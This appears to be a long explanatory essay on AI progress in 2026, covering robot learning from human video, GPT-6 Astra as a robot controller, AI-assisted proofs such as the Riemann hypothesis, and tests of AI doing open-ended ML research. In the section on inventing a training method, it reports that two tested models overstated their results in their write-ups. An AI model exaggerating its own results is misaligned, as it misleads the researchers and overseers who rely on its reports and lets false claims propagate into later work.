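Teleoperation is unlikely to close the gap. If 10,000 people each operated a robot for 2,000 hours a year, recording a billion hours would take them at least 50 years. Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) adds that most teleoperation happens in laboratories or other places that already have robots, so the data lacks variety. Companies have begun to record people instead. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure plans to pay people a billion dollars in a year to film themselves doing chores, and that its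 robots' success rate at chores has already risen sixfold.

### Learning from first-person video

Researchers particularly want first-person video, because a camera on someone's head records their hands from roughly where a humanoid robot would see its own. They usually add estimates of how the wrists and fingers moved, which stand in for the action data that video lacks. *EgoScale* (2026) used detailed hand tracking and found that more human data steadily improved the performance of robot hands with many joints.

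*HumanScale* (2026) measured how quickly the benefit grows. The researchers pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video, trained them further on robot data, and then measured how well they predicted the robot's actions. The error roughly followed

L = a − b ln D

where D is the number of hours of video and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in video lowers the error by the same amount, about 2.3b. Going from 500 to 5,000 hours therefore helps as much as going from 50 to 500. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the error would eventually become negative.

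Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better control, and *EgoStudy* (2026) lists the connection between the two as an open question. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, two models predicted recorded actions about equally well, but one plugged in a charger in nine of ten attempts and the other in only four. Success on real robots is therefore better evidence of control. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed, and the success rate on four real-robot tasks rose at every step.

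Human video may be better than robot data for pretraining. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) notes that human data could outperform an equal number of hours of robot data in the *HumanScale* experiments. *HumanScale* attributes the steady improvement to the variety of objects, skills and places in the video. *Open-HumanWAM* also describes Dyna-2, a model pretrained on a million hours of human video, which improved its performance on robot tasks.

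Most of these systems still need a little robot data at the end. GEN-1 used about an hour for each task, and Skild AI says its model needs less than an hour to learn a new skill from video. GEN-1.5 could sometimes reproduce a task after a person performed it bare-handed in front of the robot's cameras. Human recordings can therefore replace most robot data for tasks such as folding boxes or opening jars. Threading a needle may be different, because tracking hands on video doesn't measure the forces they apply.

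### How much language pretraining helps

Yu and colleagues tested whether a stronger language model controls a robot better. They compared models with 2 to 552 billion parameters, kept their weights frozen, and gave each the same action head design and the same demonstrations. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations of each task, while a 2-billion-parameter model reached 85.6% after 50.

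In the real charger task, a robot picked up the charger, passed it from one arm to the other and plugged it in. The largest model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, and the 2-billion-parameter model in four. Both models received images from three cameras, so a robot can do at least some precise work mainly by sight. But in its successful attempts, the largest model took a median of 58 seconds to align and insert the plug, which a person can do in a second or two.

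The advantage may not come from size alone. A smaller model with extensive robot pretraining succeeded in eight of ten attempts. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip, the three models succeeded in eight, seven and five of 15 attempts, but these differences could easily be due to chance. On the simulated tasks with changed objects or surroundings, a 32-billion-parameter model did worse than a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family.

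Other results suggest that web data isn't always necessary. When Physical Intelligence removed it from π0.5's training, success on familiar kinds of task fell only from 83% to 82%. When it removed data from other robots in a variety of homes, the rate at which the model followed instructions fell from 86% to 66%. Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data and still reached 99% success on some tasks. Language pretraining seems most useful when a robot has few demonstrations or faces something new, where general knowledge should help most.

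### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

GPT-6 Astra, a leading general-purpose model, can now control robots by writing numerical commands, without training for the particular robot. In tests by the robotics company Galbot, reported in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at fairly simple simulated tasks, mostly picking up objects and moving them elsewhere. π0.5, which had no training on those tasks either, succeeded in 18.

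Astra was much weaker when it had to control individual fingers. On ten tasks with simulated human-like hands, it scored 16.6 out of 100, while a version of π0.5 trained on 1,000 demonstrations scored 44.2. Together they scored 61.6, although Astra generated or corrected only about 12% of the steps. Astra often helped by detecting that the robot had missed or dropped an object and redirecting the hand. π0.5 supplied most of the finger movements, which Astra could not produce reliably.

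The difference between tasks was just as large on real robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on eight kinds of robot without any demonstrations. The model moved rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts and folded cloth in two of four, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. With one pair of human-like hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp an object, then succeeded in three out of three after people wrote scripts for the grasp.

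Astra failed some tasks because it was too slow. When controlling a humanoid robot, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one attempt to move an object took more than an hour. In a simulated flat where time kept passing while it thought, it correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but acted so late that the egg burned.

Zhou and colleagues also tested which part of a demonstration helps Astra most, running 50 attempts at simulated tasks under each condition. Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts without a demonstration, and video frames alone made no difference. Written instructions raised success to 78%, and video frames together with a record of the robot's movements raised it to 82%. For this model, at least, video frames were much less useful than information about which movements to make.

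### Whether thinking needs a body

Astra can finish software tasks that take a person a working week, yet it failed every time it tried to insert a plug using a real robot. A machine can therefore have considerable cognitive ability without fine motor control.

People can also have strong cognitive abilities without normal motor control. Stephen Hawking did much of his work in physics after motor neurone disease had taken away the use of his hands. He had grown up able-bodied, so his case doesn't show that he could have developed the same abilities without ever moving normally. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence, because they never walk unaided but usually develop normal intelligence. They can still feel, see and make some movements, so they don't show that a mind could develop without any bodily experience.

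Some researchers think concepts depend on physical experience. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they speak of grasping an argument or of prices rising. Moravec believed that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of perception and movement supports it. Generalist goes further and claims that machines can make sense of the knowledge in Wikipedia only by experiencing the physical world.

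The success of language models counts against the strongest version of this view. Brooks, who has spent his career on embodied intelligence, acknowledges that they became proficient with language without any direct experience of the world, which almost nobody had expected. This may be because people with bodies wrote the text, so a model can learn many of their physical concepts from it. The earlier experiments on spatial reasoning fit this explanation, since most of the ability came from text and training on images helped only a little.

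Second-hand knowledge may still have gaps, and some of Astra's failures look like poor physical reasoning rather than clumsiness. In the simulated flat, it held a refrigerator door open with one arm but stood where the door blocked its other arm from the food. It then let go of the door to reach inside, and the door swung shut. Zhou and colleagues designed simulated tasks that were easy to understand but required precise positioning and planned combinations of turning and moving. Astra succeeded at only 11.1% of them. General cognitive capability includes this kind of planning, even if a person or another machine carries out the plan.

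A lack of dexterity hardly affects research in mathematics or programming, but a biologist may have to handle tissue samples, and a physicist may have to align a delicate instrument. A system without dexterity can design experiments, analyse the results and operate some of the equipment through software. It would depend on people to do the remaining physical work and to report anything unexpected they saw or felt.

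## Whether these systems can do research

A system that depends on people for laboratory work could still do research in mathematics, computer science and machine learning, where most of the work is reasoning and running code. This research involves choosing a question, forming an idea, carrying out the work, checking the result and judging its worth. During 2026, AI systems became very good at carrying out mathematical work and supplied important ideas for several famous proofs, though people still chose most of the questions. Models did much worse when researchers gave them open-ended machine learning projects.

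All of these systems learned by RL as well as imitation, so their successes can't establish the strict claim. They are more relevant to the foundation claim.

### A year of mathematical proofs

Not long ago, AI's contributions to mathematics were small. In 2025, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months.

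By November 2026, AI had helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread. There is a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis implies that its error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For a billion, the square root is about 32,000, and the formula overestimates the true count of 50,847,534 by about 1,700.

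In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to settle the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a function, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy it. Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his account of what each contributed. They started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression is zero at the same point. Differentiating shows, for example, that (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity three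 at x = 1, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. There, the substitute for multiplicity was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that a calculation involving primes up to X should use a chain of about √X lifts, or 1,000 if X is a million. Each lift improves the bound by a similar amount, but the penalty for controlling the errors grows with the square of the number of lifts, and the two balance at about √X lifts. Alpöge says Claude surprised him like this tens of times and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

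People had a smaller part in finding the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from the late 2000s. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It states that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies enough, at least one variable has an influence of 1/poly(d) or more, where poly(d) is some fixed polynomial in d. A variable's influence is how much the polynomial's value tends to change when that variable flips. In a majority vote among a million people, nobody has much influence, but expressing the vote as a polynomial requires a degree close to a million. According to the conjecture, a polynomial of low degree whose value varies enough must have at least one variable with more influence than that.

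Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system reviewed existing results, proposed approaches and tested intermediate steps. It had a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice, according to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). The theorem rules out exponentially large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture, says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that most researchers hadn't expected such speedups to exist.

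OpenAI's best-known results include new algorithms. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies, and the standard method takes about n log n operations for n data points. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need slightly fewer. The algorithms also multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which was widely believed to be impossible, according to the mathematician David Harvey. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that on 24 November, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough for the Fourier transform and that no method can do better in the standard linear-circuit model. For about a million data points (log₂ n = 20), this reduces the number of operations from 21 million to 4.7 million, ignoring constant factors.

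The same day, OpenAI settled a similar question about multiplying matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s. OpenAI had brought it down to 9/4 in October and now proved that it can go no lower. For matrices with 1,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 means 5.6 million steps instead of a billion, again ignoring constants. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues were often extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have given the wrong answer.

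A day earlier, first Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The problem compares two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent, which for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) are ad − bc and ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a power of the matrix's size. Both companies proved that the permanent needs more, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that their lower bounds are still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes for an n × n matrix.

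### Choosing the question

People had posed all of these questions long before a model answered them, and posing them was often hard. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis began with a broad question about when quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones, then found a precise statement about polynomials and proved that it would answer a large part of that question. The system at Physical Superintelligence could start from their statement.

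Claude's work in August on the zeros is a partial exception, since nobody had asked for it. But mathematicians had been trying to raise that percentage for decades, so Claude had moved from one established problem to a neighbouring one.

A researcher also has to judge which problems are within reach, and models have not been reliable at this. Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05%, and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. It didn't consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Human forecasters on the website Metaculus weren't much better. In July they expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035.

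### Where the ideas came from

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). He points to months of guidance by Levent Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human expert. Alpöge says he chose the approach in the early stages, but he gives Claude much of the credit for what came later.

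AI doesn't always need such guidance to do mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Someone still had to pick the problems and write the prompts, but the model presumably came up with the ideas for the proofs. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks we will remember the Riemann proof as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken people in mathematics (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates, 2026). The October results are better evidence that AI has overtaken people than the Riemann proof is, because a person contributed so much to that proof.

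OpenAI's work is hard to describe more exactly because the company has named no human authors on its results since May. A spokesperson told Quanta that one paper was the work of everyone at OpenAI. In September, the company's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Rumours about the proof's origin were already circulating among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

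The models' ideas also depended on what people had written. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture in May using what the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but Gowers thinks no human should get credit for the solution. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio found that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few if any people know all of that well, so the proof may be an example of skill generalization, in which a model combines knowledge that no single source had put together. The model could have learned the knowledge by imitation, but it isn't clear from the published accounts how much of the skill in combining it came from RL.

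### The creative leap

When Zahavy argues that language models can't "jump", he means that they can't arrive at new axioms, not that they can't deduce what follows from them. Einstein made the same distinction in a 1952 letter, writing that the path from experience to axioms is intuitive, not logical.

The proofs of 2026 don't directly refute Zahavy's argument, because each is a deduction from axioms that mathematicians settled on long ago. But deduction also requires leaps. Even if a mathematician had only ten possible moves at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ ways to write a 100-step argument, far too many to try in turn, so somebody has to see which direction is promising. The rules of logic gave Alpöge and Claude no reason to replace multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. They found that step by analogy, which is closer to what Zahavy calls a leap than to what he calls deduction.

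Physics is also harder to check than mathematics, because a physical theory can be consistent and still false. Einstein could not have used a proof checker to confirm that gravity bends light. He had to judge his assumptions by their simplicity and their fit with other physics, years before an eclipse provided the first good test. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that models can find surprising ways to reach a known goal, but weaker evidence about whether a model could decide, without a quick test, that a basic assumption needs replacing.

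### Carrying out the work and checking it

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no version for people to read. He said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Ordinary refereeing would have taken years, but the community that maintains Lean certified the proof in a day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, matched what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that the proof's conclusion was Mathlib's statement and not something subtly different. Several independent checkers then went through the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with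 mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Such checking makes it possible for a system that makes mistakes to complete very long work. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic researchers released a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines. Suppose a model had a one in 10,000 chance of making a fatal error on each line and could never correct it. It would then get even the short version right only about once in 2,000 attempts. Lean reports an error as soon as it finds one, so the model can repair it and carry on. LeCun's argument assumed that the model never recovers from an error, and that assumption doesn't hold here.

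Models can also check work that isn't in Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempted another proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. This is useful, but a model that finds some errors may have missed others. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work but checks its output himself.

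### Inventing a training method

AI research is one test of less structured work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of training AI systems. Human researchers had recently found a good one that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and Epoch AI measured how much of the human method's gain each model's best attempt achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable's to 50.2.

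Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. This failure of checking is serious in research because later work would build on the false claims. A proof checker would have rejected an exaggerated theorem, but a report on an experiment has no comparable safeguard.

Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores aren't evidence that they could have invented it. Even with that knowledge, they didn't match the people who had made the method work, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

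In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering on both. The researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both.

These are small tests, and the standard was high. Epoch AI compared its models with a method that had already succeeded, whereas most researchers who try to invent a better training method fail. Leading machine-learning conferences reject about three-quarters of submitted papers. If each of the agents' two projects had a one in four chance of acceptance, there would be a 56% chance of both being rejected. Even so, the results contrast sharply with those in mathematics, because the agents could do the engineering but did not produce research that experts accepted.

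### Why checkable work came first

One explanation is that RL suits tasks with checkable answers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

Epoch AI's test complicates this explanation, because its task had a numerical score. The models could measure whether a method worked, but each measurement required an experiment that took time and money. Lean, by contrast, can check a short step of a proof in seconds. The success of RL may therefore depend on how quickly, cheaply and often answers can be checked, as well as whether they can be checked at all.

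Another explanation is that people rarely write down the reasoning behind good judgement, such as why they abandoned a training method. But mathematicians leave out their false starts too, and models have become excellent at mathematics. So the missing record can't be the whole explanation, unless reinforcement learning made up for it in mathematics by letting models try their own approaches and find out which ones fail.

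New research may also need concepts outside the training data, as Byrnes argues with his linear algebra thought experiment. That idea fits the Riemann proof's heavy use of existing number theory, but it explains the training-method result less well. New training methods usually combine familiar ingredients, so a model that lacked only new concepts should have managed better than 2%. Slow feedback and poor experimental judgement seem more likely causes of that result, though two tests aren't enough to be sure.

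### Judging what a result is worth

Mathematicians want a proof to show why a statement is true, not just that it is. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had made a similar point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, and that companies harm the field by using famous problems as benchmarks.

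In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the signatories, writes that after a result is proved, other mathematicians have to digest it and use it in their own work. Over time they restate it in its natural generality, find a better proof and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao calls this canonicalization and considers it the stage that AI is least able to improve, because it requires broad agreement about what matters. He adds that AI's success depends on it, since models learn from theories that people have organised in this way. If models produce proofs faster than people can digest them, future models may have less of this material to imitate.

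Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The code establishes that the hypothesis is true, and other mathematicians can now rely on that result.

The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline of the shortened Riemann proof and a longer guide to the original. Specialists who had proved a special case of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture are preparing a shorter account of the full proof. Human experts have explained OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann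 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). People are doing much of the explaining in these cases. A model that could reliably pick out the ideas worth keeping from a long proof would be doing a part of research that no current checker can score.

### From mathematics to other research

Progress in mathematics has changed some forecasts about research in general. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Yudkowsky similarly expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

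Others expect a longer wait. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kapoor and his co-authors also expect rapid progress, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

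Patel's forecast for AI research depends on whether progress there will resemble progress in mathematics. Some of the field's goals are easy to measure, such as a lower pretraining loss, and developers can run many small experiments automatically. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full scale is expensive. The models Epoch AI tested fell far short even with a measurable goal, but they were older than the strongest systems of November 2026. A fair test of those newer systems would need a training method that people discovered after the systems' training data ended.
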